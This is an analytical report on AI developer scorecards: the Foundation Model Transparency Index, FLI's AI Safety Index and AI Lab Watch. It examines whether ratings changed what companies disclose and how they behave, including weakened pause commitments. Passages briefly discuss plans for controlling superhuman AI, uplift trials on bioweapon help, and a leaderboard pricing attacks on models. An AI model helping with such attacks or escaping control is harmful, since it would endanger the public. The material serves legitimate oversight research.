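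Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) approached 23 companies for the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and only seven agreed to write a report. The researchers wrote reports on six others, including Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Every company could respond to its draft score. These responses clarified or updated an average of 19 indicators and raised scores by almost ten points.

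*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which introduced the index, aimed both to encourage developers to share more and to track whether they were becoming more or less transparent. Asking companies for reports encourages disclosure but makes changes in transparency harder to track, because companies know things that a search cannot find. The 2023 search probably also missed some public information. When the researchers did a similar search in 2025, an AI agent working alongside them found relevant material they had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company. Some of the rise in 2024 may therefore reflect better collection of facts that were already public.

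### Six companies over three editions

The index scored six companies in every edition. The table gives their scores, some calculated from the changes that Bommasani et al. and Wan et al. report.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | +1 |
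| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −23 |
| **Average of the six** | **35.8** | **53.8** | **43.0** | **+7.2** |
| All companies in the edition | 37 | 58 | 41 | +4 |

The six companies gained an average of 18 points in the second edition and lost 11 in the third. Almost all of the net gain comes from AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells language models to businesses. The other five averaged 38.0 in the first edition, 49.6 in the second and 38.4 in the third.

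### What companies published when asked

The best evidence that the index changed disclosure comes from the 2024 reports. Bommasani and colleagues recorded which facts were public before they contacted the companies and which the companies published during the process. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which raised their scores by an average of 14.2 points. Without these points, the 2024 average would have been about 44.

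Governments were also putting pressure on developers at the time, but the companies published many of these facts in the index's own reports, in response to requests for them, so those requests were at least the immediate cause. Some companies might have published the same facts later anyway.

AI21 Labs is the clearest case of a developer disclosing more. The first two editions scored it on the same model, Jurassic-2, so it gained 50 points by telling the public more about that model. During the process, AI21 Labs published its first Jurassic-2 model card, a short document describing the model and its limits. Meta and OpenAI also kept the same models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, but gained only six points and one point, respectively. OpenAI's one new disclosure was about a tool for detecting machine-written text, which it had withdrawn because it was inaccurate.

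Six companies gave new information about how much computing they had used for training, four about energy and two about carbon emissions. Writer, a US company that sells AI to businesses, reported using 1,024 chips for 74 days, or 910,000 chip-hours. But 1,024 chips running for 74 days would make about 1.8 million chip-hours. The chips may have stood idle half the time, or one of the figures may be wrong, so outsiders can question the disclosure but can't tell from it how much computing Writer used.

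Some of the gain came from companies that had little to disclose on a topic. The average score on data labour (the people who write or label training data) rose from 17% to 50%, but three of the 14 companies earned their points largely by stating that they used no such workers outside their own organisation. The other 11 averaged 36%.

Companies also tended to answer the easier questions. Twelve of the 14 described their model's risks and eight demonstrated them, but only five had published tests for unintentional harm and four for deliberate misuse. Scores on outside access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. Companies told the researchers that they withheld some facts to protect trade secrets or avoid lawsuits. In other cases they did not have the information, which would have been costly to find or was held by a supplier. Getting approval from lawyers, engineers and executives was a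 further obstacle at large companies.

### A low score or a direct request?

In 2024, the eight companies that had also been scored in 2023 averaged 58, only one point more than the six scored for the first time. If bad scores in 2023 had shamed companies into disclosing more, the gap should have been larger.

Bommasani and colleagues took the idea for this comparison from a 2019 study of face recognition by Raji and Buolamwini. An earlier audit had named three companies whose products worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, those three had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two companies the audit had left out had gaps as large as the first three had started with. Being named appears to have led the companies to change the products themselves.

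The FMTI comparison shows no such advantage for companies that already had a score, but it is an imperfect test. The newcomers had been able to read the indicators and the first results, so they knew what the researchers wanted and how a poor score would look. Companies that release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, also tend to score higher, and three of the six newcomers had done so, compared with three of the eight returning companies. As with the unrated companies in Sharkey and Bromley's study, the prospect of being rated may have been enough to prompt the newcomers to act.

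Customers probably played a part too. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked about their products' transparency. In 2025, the four companies that mainly sell models to other businesses averaged 68, and the other nine averaged 29. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask what data the model was trained on. IBM, which scored 95, advertises its models as trustworthy for business use. The index may give such a company a format for facts its customers already want and a high score to show them. But Amazon, also one of the four, scored only 39.

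### Why the average fell in 2025

The average for all companies fell by 17 points between the second and third editions, but the set of companies also changed. Five of the 14 companies in the 2024 edition dropped out, and they had averaged about 63. The four that joined in 2025 averaged 21.5 (DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and the image generator Midjourney 14 each). The next table adjusts for these changes in two steps.

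| Companies compared | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own report both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

The last row leaves out Anthropic and Mistral, a French developer, because the researchers, rather than the companies, wrote their 2025 reports. Companies that wrote their own reports that year averaged 54, compared with 25 for those that did not.

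One reason is that a company's own report can include facts that outsiders can't find. Another is that companies willing to write a report may be more open in general. To test the second explanation, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as its model's weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports met 4.6 of the six on average, compared with 3.5 for the others. The companies that wrote no report seem more secretive, but the difference is proportionally smaller than the gap in total scores. The last row of the table may therefore understate the fall, since it covers only companies that were still willing to take part.

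The share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's official results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined to write one in 2025. One company told the researchers that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another that it was too busy.

Companies that refused also faced different consequences. The researchers scored Anthropic and xAI without a report from them, but they gave Microsoft no score. In 2024 they gave no score to any company that refused, including xAI. A company that expected a very low score could therefore avoid it by not replying, whereas not replying would lower its score if every missing answer counted as zero.

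### Harder indicators

Wan and colleagues kept nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. They adapted, split or merged others to make 36, and wrote 55 new ones. Many of the new versions are stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, even one as vague as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

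Some changes made the test easier. For several topics, the researchers now ask for the five largest sources of data instead of all of them. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it. It is therefore hard to say how much the new list lowered a typical company's score. The seven companies that wrote their own reports scored slightly lower in 2025 than in 2024. If the new list lowered their scores by ten points, they disclosed more in 2025, but if it had no effect, they disclosed slightly less.

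Some companies' scores also changed far more than the average, in both directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29, OpenAI 14, AI21 Labs nine, Google six and Amazon two. IBM and Meta were four points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart in 2025, when both were scored on the same list of indicators. A harder list could lower both scores, but it would not by itself create such a large gap. Some new indicators, such as one on protections for business customers, suit IBM better than Meta, but they are too few to explain the difference.

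Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret because the list of indicators changed, Mistral stopped writing its own report, and the index scored a closed model, Mistral Medium 3, instead of an open one, Mistral 7B. Releasing a closed model is a change in conduct as well as in disclosure, since outsiders cannot download the model and study it. But the score alone does not show how many of the 37 points Mistral lost because of that decision.

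### Facts that companies stopped publishing

Wan and colleagues also compared what companies disclosed on the same subject in 2024 and 2025, which avoids the problem of the changed list. AI21 Labs had reported training Jurassic-2 on 1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, and had given figures for computing, energy and carbon emissions. It gave none of these for its 2025 model, Jamba 1.6. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of computing for GPT-4 but named no supplier for o3. Meta had disclosed that it used 16,000 chips for Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the hours, not the number of chips.

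The companies disclosed less about their new models, though they did not retract anything about the older ones. For anyone using or regulating the current models, this has much the same effect as a retraction. Answering one year's questionnaire evidently did not commit a company to disclosing the same facts about its next model.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) gives two examples that do not depend on the index's questions. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, so the decline at Meta was at least partly real. Google was late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and British lawmakers asked whether it had broken a public promise.

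Some companies now give reasons for withholding information. Anthropic used the same sentence about protecting competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 indicators. Google argued that disclosing how much computing power it used, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods and attackers reverse-engineer its models.

IBM disclosed everything on the list about the resources behind its model, which shows that a company can do this and stay in business. But IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost only $10 million. A developer that spends far more on a model probably has more to lose by revealing how it built the model. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about computing for the models thought to have used the most of it. This fits the economic theory described earlier, in which companies stay silent when disclosure costs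 them more than it brings in.

Wan and colleagues say the third edition of the index, in 2025, also prompted some companies to disclose how they protect their models' weights from theft. Of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to improve their security, 11 had published nothing about these protections by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described them, including Anthropic and Google, which cited security as a reason for withholding other facts.

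### Why the largest developers score in the middle

Five companies in the 2025 index belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of the most advanced AI. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, and all five ranked between fourth and ninth out of 13. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

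Earlier scores fit this explanation. The same five companies' scores ranged from 12 to 54 in 2023, from 41 to 60 in 2024 and from 31 to 46 in 2025. Amazon, which scored lowest of all in 2023, caught up and stayed level with the others, while Meta, which scored highest, lost its lead. A company that only wants to avoid embarrassment would catch up as Amazon did, but would have no reason to keep disclosing more than its competitors, as Meta once did.

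Regression to the mean could explain some of this convergence. It would not usually move the former leader to last place, but with only five companies it could.

The companies may also score alike because they have similar resources and business interests. They are rich enough to employ people who write usage and privacy policies, which earn points for the use of a model, and they compete fiercely over data and computing, which they keep secret. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI did. Shared business interests explain this overlap better than the idea that each company was aiming for a respectable total, which would give them less reason to earn points on the same indicators. Wan and colleagues also considered whether the Forum coordinates what its members disclose and know of no evidence that it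 does.

Interviews could help to separate these explanations. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kogen of a similar index that ranked technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the index's internal documents, spoke to representatives of 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. The FMTI's researchers have talked to developers at length, but they also score those developers, which gives the companies a reason to tell them that they take the index seriously.

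### Does the index measure transparency?

Eight days after the index first appeared, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) criticized it on the blog of EleutherAI, a group that develops open-source AI models. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Its main example was GPT-4, which scored 48. They thought researchers would give it zero, because OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it built the model.

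They also objected to the score of BLOOM-Z, a model that a large scientific collaboration had built in the open. The index gave it 53, and they rescored it at 85. Some of the difference came from facts they said the researchers had missed, such as who owned the computers, which was in a paper linked from the model's documentation. Another part came from questions that make little sense for a free download, since developers who give a model away can't count the people it affects, at least without spying on its users. The critics acknowledged that they had worked on the model or belonged to institutions that had, so their score is not neutral. But their complaint about missed facts is plausible, given what the AI agent later found.

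The critics also objected to how the index weighted its indicators. By their count, only three of the 100 points depended on releasing the model and its training data, which other researchers need to check a developer's claims. The index's creators replied that releasing a model helps a developer earn six points. The critics answered that GPT-4 had earned five of those six, although OpenAI had not released it.

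Several indicators cover how a developer handles its users' data. The critics also quote the authors' reply that a developer could earn these points by stating that it does not store or sell such data. The critics thought it unreasonable to penalise researchers for not denying something they obviously did not do.

The two sides want transparency for different readers. A scientist who wants to reproduce a model needs its data and code, and gets little help from a list of forbidden uses, which a hospital choosing a model might need more. In his newsletter, Interconnects (2023), Lambert defined transparency as "openness in good faith", a reasonable ideal but hard to turn into yes-or-no questions. The index can be useful to customers and still mislead anyone who thinks OpenAI's score of 48 means it had revealed about half of what matters.

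Later editions dealt with some of the objections. From 2024, companies could supply facts that a search might miss. In 2025, a company had to publish its code and prompts for a test to count as reproducible, and new indicators measured whether outsiders could recreate the training data. These changes made it harder to score well with general descriptions.

EleutherAI's post also predicted that the index would become "mostly pay-to-win", because large companies could hire people to write documents for every indicator. The results partly support this, since effort does raise scores. AI21 Labs gained 19 points in 2025 just by responding to its draft score, and IBM copied the format of the researchers' sample answers almost throughout. But two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored far above Google, Amazon and Meta, which are much richer.

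### Influence on laws

Wan and colleagues write that policymakers incorporated the 2023 index into the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and into the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. If so, the index may have had more effect through legislation than through its scores, as Bommasani had hoped.

This claim comes from the researchers who created the index, and it needs qualification. The EU's draft already contained transparency requirements when the index appeared, so the index could have shaped only their details. The American text was a proposal, which requires no disclosure unless Congress passes it. Comparing the drafts from before and after October 2023 would show which requirements were new and matched the index's indicators.

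Bommasani was one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act. His work on the index may have informed the code, even if no official ever looked at a company's score.

The law has also influenced the index. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the EU's AI Office has issued a template for it. Wan and colleagues matched their 2025 indicators to that template. The Act requires little other public disclosure. Developers must give some information to regulators and to businesses that build on their models, but the index gives no credit for that.

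The Act's duties for these developers took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties due to start a year later. Wan and colleagues believe this was too late to affect the 2025 scores, and they expect developers to disclose more about training data from 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that transparency declined in 2025. As of October 2026, the December 2025 edition of the transparency index appears to be the latest. If the next edition shows that developers disclose more about training data, the law will be the most likely cause. If it shows that they disclose more about subjects no law requires them to publish, such as how much a model cost to build, that would be better evidence that the index still influences them directly.

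## Have AI safety grades changed what AI developers do?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first graded AI developers on safety in December 2024. Since then, more of them have answered its questions, and more have published safety frameworks. These policies set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. One developer published its whistleblowing policy after FLI recommended doing so. There is much less evidence that developers act more safely. Four of them, including the one with the highest grade, have weakened promises to pause development if their models become too dangerous.

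### How the panel grades a company

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The existential safety domain covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

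FLI's staff gather evidence from company documents, news reports, outside researchers' tests of the models, and a survey they send to each company (35 questions in 2026). Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator within a domain counts, so one may give the most weight to whether outsiders can test a model before its release, and another to whether the company checks if its models could help someone make biological weapons.

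FLI converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F, and averages them twice. If R reviewers grade a domain and give the grades g₁ to g_R, then

Domain score = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_R) ÷ R

Overall score = (sum of the six domain scores) ÷ 6

The overall score is then converted back to a letter. Judging by the published grades, each company gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7.

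Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each existential safety indicator would make up 4.2% of the overall score and each information sharing indicator 1.7%. Two of the information sharing indicators concern the company's dealings with FLI itself: whether it answered FLI's survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, also an FLI project, against building superintelligence before it is safe.

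The reviewers grade on an absolute scale, so all nine companies' grades could rise at once. FLI cannot verify what companies report and assumes it is true. It also acknowledges that a company that does little is hard to distinguish from one that discloses little. The overall grade therefore mixes disclosure with conduct. The current-harms domain comes closest to measuring conduct, because it uses outsiders' tests and records of real incidents.

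### Grades since December 2024

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered six companies, and all six have stayed in the index. One of them, Zhipu AI, is now called Z.ai.

| Company | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
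| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| **Average of the first six** | **1.25** | **1.57** | **1.74** | **1.63** |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
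| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies answering the survey | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

As of October 2026, the July edition appears to be the latest. FLI published both of its earlier winter editions in December.

The average grade of the original six companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* rose for a year and then slipped. Much of the initial rise came from a change in the questions. In 2024, the domain now called information sharing dealt largely with lobbying, testimony to policymakers and company leaders' statements about catastrophic risk. The July 2025 *AI Safety Index* (2025) moved lobbying to another domain and added indicators on whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions and a description of how the models should behave.

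OpenAI went from a D- to a B in that domain. The published letter grades give only a range for each domain score, so this domain's share of the rise in the six companies' average can only be estimated, at between 50% and 70%. Google DeepMind's overall score rose by 0.21, although its average in the other five domains fell.

FLI has changed its indicators less since then. In July 2026 it kept all 35 from December 2025 and added two on current harms, one about safety incidents and one about military use. Scores can still change a lot without an obvious reason. DeepSeek scored 0.37, 1.02 and 0.47 in three editions, though it had no safety framework and did not answer the survey in any of them.

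Reviewers may have been more lenient towards Chinese companies in December 2025 because that edition included an explanation of Chinese regulation. But they had a similar explanation in July 2026, when the scores of all three Chinese companies fell. Whatever the cause, a change of one or two tenths of a point is weak evidence that a company has changed.

### A letter lost by 0.03 points

OpenAI scored 2.31 in the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.28 in July 2026. A C+ starts at 2.3, so the 0.03 drop lowered its grade from C+ to C. Google DeepMind's score fell more, by 0.07, over the same period, but its grade stayed at C.

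The July 2026 report gives OpenAI two different new grades for the same score of 2.28. The scorecard shows a C, with an arrow marking a drop, but the paragraph that introduces the results gives a C+. The C fits the published scale and matches the grade on the Future of Life Institute's web page for the index and in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Rounding to the nearest letter grade would give OpenAI a C+, but it would also give Anthropic a B-, which Anthropic did not get.

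A few small differences of opinion could produce a fall of 0.03. If five reviewers grade a domain and one gives OpenAI a B- instead of a B, the domain score drops by 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.06 and the overall score by 0.06 ÷ 6 = 0.01. Three such changes would account for the whole fall. Two reviewers had also left the panel and one had joined. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the remaining reviewers had become stricter.

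The small net change also combines declines in three domains with improvements in two. OpenAI's grade fell from B to C+ in risk assessment, from C+ to C in governance and from B to B- in information sharing. It rose from C- to C on current harms and from D to D+ on existential safety. For judging whether OpenAI has become safer, these five changes are more informative than the loss of the plus in its overall grade.

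### How companies responded to the survey

Most developers did not cooperate at first. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI declined to support the 2024 edition, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to material they had already published. Only xAI and Zhipu AI answered the institute's questions.

OpenAI began answering in July 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in December 2025, and Meta in July 2026. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new in December, although an FLI press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), calls the December answers a win for transparency, with five leading companies taking part for the first time. The other three, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai, had already answered in July.

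These answers are the clearest effect of the index, because no company would fill in FLI's survey if the index did not exist. FLI publishes the answers in full. As with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies disclosed more when asked directly.

Something other than the grades may have persuaded companies to answer the survey. FLI cut it from 85 questions to 34 between the first two editions, which made it much less work. In 2024, a company that did not take part lost one grade step in one domain. This lowered its score by about 0.3 points in that domain and only 0.05 points overall, so the penalty alone gave companies little reason to answer. They may have cared more about how a refusal would look.

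In the last two editions, every company that answered ranked above every company that did not. As with the transparency index, their answers may have raised their scores, or better companies may have been more willing to take part.

xAI answered the first three surveys and then stopped, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. At least a third of that fall came from governance and information sharing. Both domains depend partly on the survey, which had 16 questions about whistleblowing alone. Some of xAI's fall may therefore reflect missing answers, although its grades for risk assessment and its safety framework also dropped.

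### Whistleblowing policies

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed changes that each company could make with "relatively modest effort" to raise its score in the institute's index. It urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. The index had not prompted OpenAI to publish its policy, which it did only after journalists revealed that its staff agreements contained highly restrictive clauses against criticising the company.

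By December 2025, Anthropic had described its policy in the survey and promised to publish it soon, and Google DeepMind had shared details of its own. By July 2026, Anthropic had published its policy, while Google DeepMind and Meta had shared details in the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. xAI had published nothing comparable.

Anthropic's policy is plausibly an effect of the index. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made a specific recommendation, the company responded in FLI's survey, and the policy appeared before the next edition. But on 30 July 2025, less than two weeks after the recommendation, a coalition of more than 30 organisations and experts made the same demand, according to FLI's newsletter. FLI belonged to the coalition, so Anthropic may have responded to the wider campaign rather than to its grade.

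A published policy does not guarantee that employees can speak up safely. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in July 2026 that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company. They also cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and dissent among its staff over military contracts.

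The published policies give staff several ways to report a concern, some of them anonymous, and cover AI-specific problems such as breaches of a safety framework. But even the best companies' policies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating a report and for checking that the reporting system works.

### Recommendations that companies did not follow

Other recommendations from July 2025 had less effect. FLI asked Zhipu AI to publish the safety framework it had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A year later the company, now Z.ai, still had not published one, although it had answered all four of FLI's surveys.

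FLI also asked every company to publish a concrete, if imperfect, first plan for controlling AI that matches or surpasses people. In July 2026, its reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy. A company can publish a whistleblowing policy it already has, but a credible control plan would require research that nobody has completed, so the grades could hardly have led a company to produce one within a year.

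Companies even seem to have run fewer uplift trials, in which researchers measure how much an AI model helps people with a dangerous task, such as planning a biological attack. The 2024 edition listed such trials by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In July 2025, reviewers credited only Anthropic with a trial on bioterrorism. In July 2026, they found that none of the nine companies had run an uplift trial on the flagship model under review.

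These counts are not strictly comparable, because the 2024 edition included looser studies, such as one in which experts compared a model's answers with other experts' answers. A developer may also consider a trial on an earlier model sufficient. But running an uplift trial is closer to conduct than publishing a policy is, and the index has had an indicator for such trials since 2024. If the grades strongly affected conduct, the number of trials should not have fallen to zero.

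### Better frameworks, weaker promises

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks by December 2024. Meta and xAI had joined them by December 2025, and the total was still five in July 2026. The table compares the original six companies' grades for their frameworks with their grades for current harms. Each cell lists the grades from the four editions in order.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
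|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+, C, C+, B- | B-, B-, C+, B- |
| OpenAI | D-, C, C+, C+ | D+, B, C-, C |
| Google DeepMind | D-, D+, C+, C | C+, C+, C, C |
| Meta | F, D+, D+, C- | D, D+, D+, D- |
| xAI | F, D+, D+, D | D, D+, F, F |
| Z.ai | F, F, D-, D- | D+, D, D, C- |

All six companies' grades for frameworks rose from December 2024 to July 2026. Their grades for current harms rose at two companies, fell at three and did not change at Anthropic. Grades for documents therefore improved much more consistently than those for product behavior.

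A company could have become more careful and still have received a lower current-harms grade. FLI changed the tests over time and added military use as an indicator in July 2026. Cumming attributes much of the decline in grades in December 2025 to incidents involving OpenAI's ChatGPT. More people also use these products each year, so harm can increase even if the products are no more dangerous.

The framework grades also don't reflect an important retreat. All six companies in the first edition had signed commitments at the Seoul summit to produce frameworks with conditions for pausing development if they could not manage the risks. The 2024 reviewers thought none of the three frameworks then available described such a pause clearly enough.

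By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic replaced its promise with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, between the third and fourth editions of the index. According to the reviewers, OpenAI's updated framework also allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind had in effect dropped its earlier commitment to pause.

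Yet in the same edition, Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B- and Meta's from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed the same, and only Google DeepMind's fell. The reviewers credited Anthropic with detailed definitions and thresholds, a named officer responsible for the policy, and outside reviews of its risk reports, all of which a company can add while weakening its framework's central promise.

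The choice of indicators may also have contributed. In 2024, conditions for pausing were a separate indicator. Since July 2025, the domain has had four broad indicators, which FLI took from SaferAI, another organisation that rates developers' frameworks. Reviewers can still mark a company down for dropping its conditions for pausing, but those conditions no longer have their own indicator.

Anthropic kept first place in the index after weakening its promise. It finished 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI. Frameworks make up only a sixth of the overall score, so even an A+ for OpenAI's framework would not have closed the gap. One reviewer argued that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, which, if true, made it easier for other companies to lower their standards.

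Press coverage conveyed the companies' retreat better than the grades did. Axios put the retreat in its headline and reported that the companies had weakened key commitments while their models became more powerful. FLI's comments may therefore put more pressure on companies than its letter grades do, at least when journalists repeat the comments.

The weaker promises do not by themselves show that the companies behave differently. If Anthropic would never have paused alone, its new policy only describes more accurately what it would do, but if it would have paused, the public has lost a safeguard. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, is more pessimistic. In a quote published with the web version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), he says that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. The report itself makes the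 narrower finding that the promises now depend on what competitors do.

### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

In December 2025, a Fortune headline named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as having received some of the worst grades possible (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). The Future of Life Institute intends its *AI Safety Index* to create this kind of "reputational pressure", according to a two-page summary of the index (2026). After the article, Meta answered the index's survey for the first time and improved its score, xAI stopped answering and its score fell, and DeepSeek still did not answer.

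Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth makes its progress look larger than it was. Only 0.07 points had previously separated those places. Meta would have come fourth in July 2026 even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai had both fallen below 0.9.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that Meta had run more internal and external tests and described its risks in more detail. Meta also offered rewards for reporting flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But the reviewers linked its new attitude to AI risk to a change of leadership, which could explain the improvements even if the index had no effect. Meta's grade for current harms fell, and one reviewer cited its record on children's safety and a $375 million jury finding against it.

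xAI's fall is harder to reconcile with the idea that bad grades shame companies into improving. It had published a framework by December 2025, but reviewers found in July 2026 that nothing in its procedures connected a dangerous test result to a decision about releasing a model. They also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of others, including minors, contributed to its F for current harms. It had already received an F in that domain in December, so these reports do not explain why its overall score fell.

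### Grades or new laws?

New laws, rather than the grades, could well explain the frameworks. FLI itself writes that five companies published and updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Its reviewers compared the companies' practices with the EU's code of practice and with state laws in California, New York and Illinois. New York's law, the RAISE Act, was signed in December 2025, the same month the third edition came out, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025). Any change between that edition and the next could therefore be a response to the law or the grades.

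The pattern across countries fits the legal explanation fairly well. Four American developers have frameworks, as does Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. Three Chinese developers and the French company Mistral do not. If grades alone produced frameworks, at least one of the Chinese companies should have published one by now, since Z.ai has received four grades and DeepSeek three.

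Neither comparison is decisive. Chinese companies may care less about a Western report card, and FLI acknowledges that publishing voluntary safety policies is less common in Chinese corporate culture. Mistral is a problem for the legal explanation because it is based in the European Union and still had no framework. FLI first graded Mistral in July 2026, so the company has not yet had a chance to respond to a grade.

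Meta and xAI may also have published their frameworks because they had already promised to. Both agreed in Seoul to do so, months before FLI graded anyone. FLI noted in its first edition that neither had yet published one, and gave both an F in that domain. That reminder may have led them to publish sooner.

Even a correlation between grades and new laws would not show that the index influenced the laws, because FLI also campaigns for regulation. In February 2026, it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI rules. A legislator who cites a poor grade may have heard of it from FLI's lobbyists. To show that the grades mattered, researchers would need to find a provision that legislators added because of them, or a change by a company that no law or earlier promise required. The survey answers meet that test, and Anthropic's whistleblowing policy may too.

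### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch identifies measures that could reduce extreme risks from AI and reports which companies have adopted them. Another of his sites, AI Safety Claims, examines what developers say about the safety of their models. FLI says both sites inspired its index, but in describing them it does not mention any developer that changed its conduct in response.

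AI Lab Watch has traceably influenced the index. Since July 2025, FLI has used the site's list of companies' technical safety research as evidence for one of the four indicators in the existential safety domain. A company that publishes more of this research could therefore get a better grade from FLI partly because of Stein-Perlman's work, even if nobody at the company has read his site.

By July 2026, AI Lab Watch had not been updated since 15 September 2025, and FLI's staff had to add newer research themselves. A developer that changed its practices after the last update would see no difference in its assessment on the site, so the site cannot reward recent improvements.

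## Do the scorecards of AI developers agree with one another?

Scorecards based on companies' documents and their answers to raters' questions broadly agree that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are ahead of the other large developers. This is partly because the scorecards use the same evidence, and they agree much less about who comes next. Tests of the models themselves can produce a different order, and a company may come first or last depending on which of its models the rater tests and what the rater tests for.

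### What each scorecard observes

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) records what developers disclose. In 2026, SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, counted how often Chinese developers publish safety tests. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores written policies. The AI Safety Index relies on experts' judgement of what companies do, and AI Lab Watch relies on its creator's judgement.

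Three newer scorecards measure how models behave. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models by what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, and Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, each launched a scorecard at the start of December 2026.

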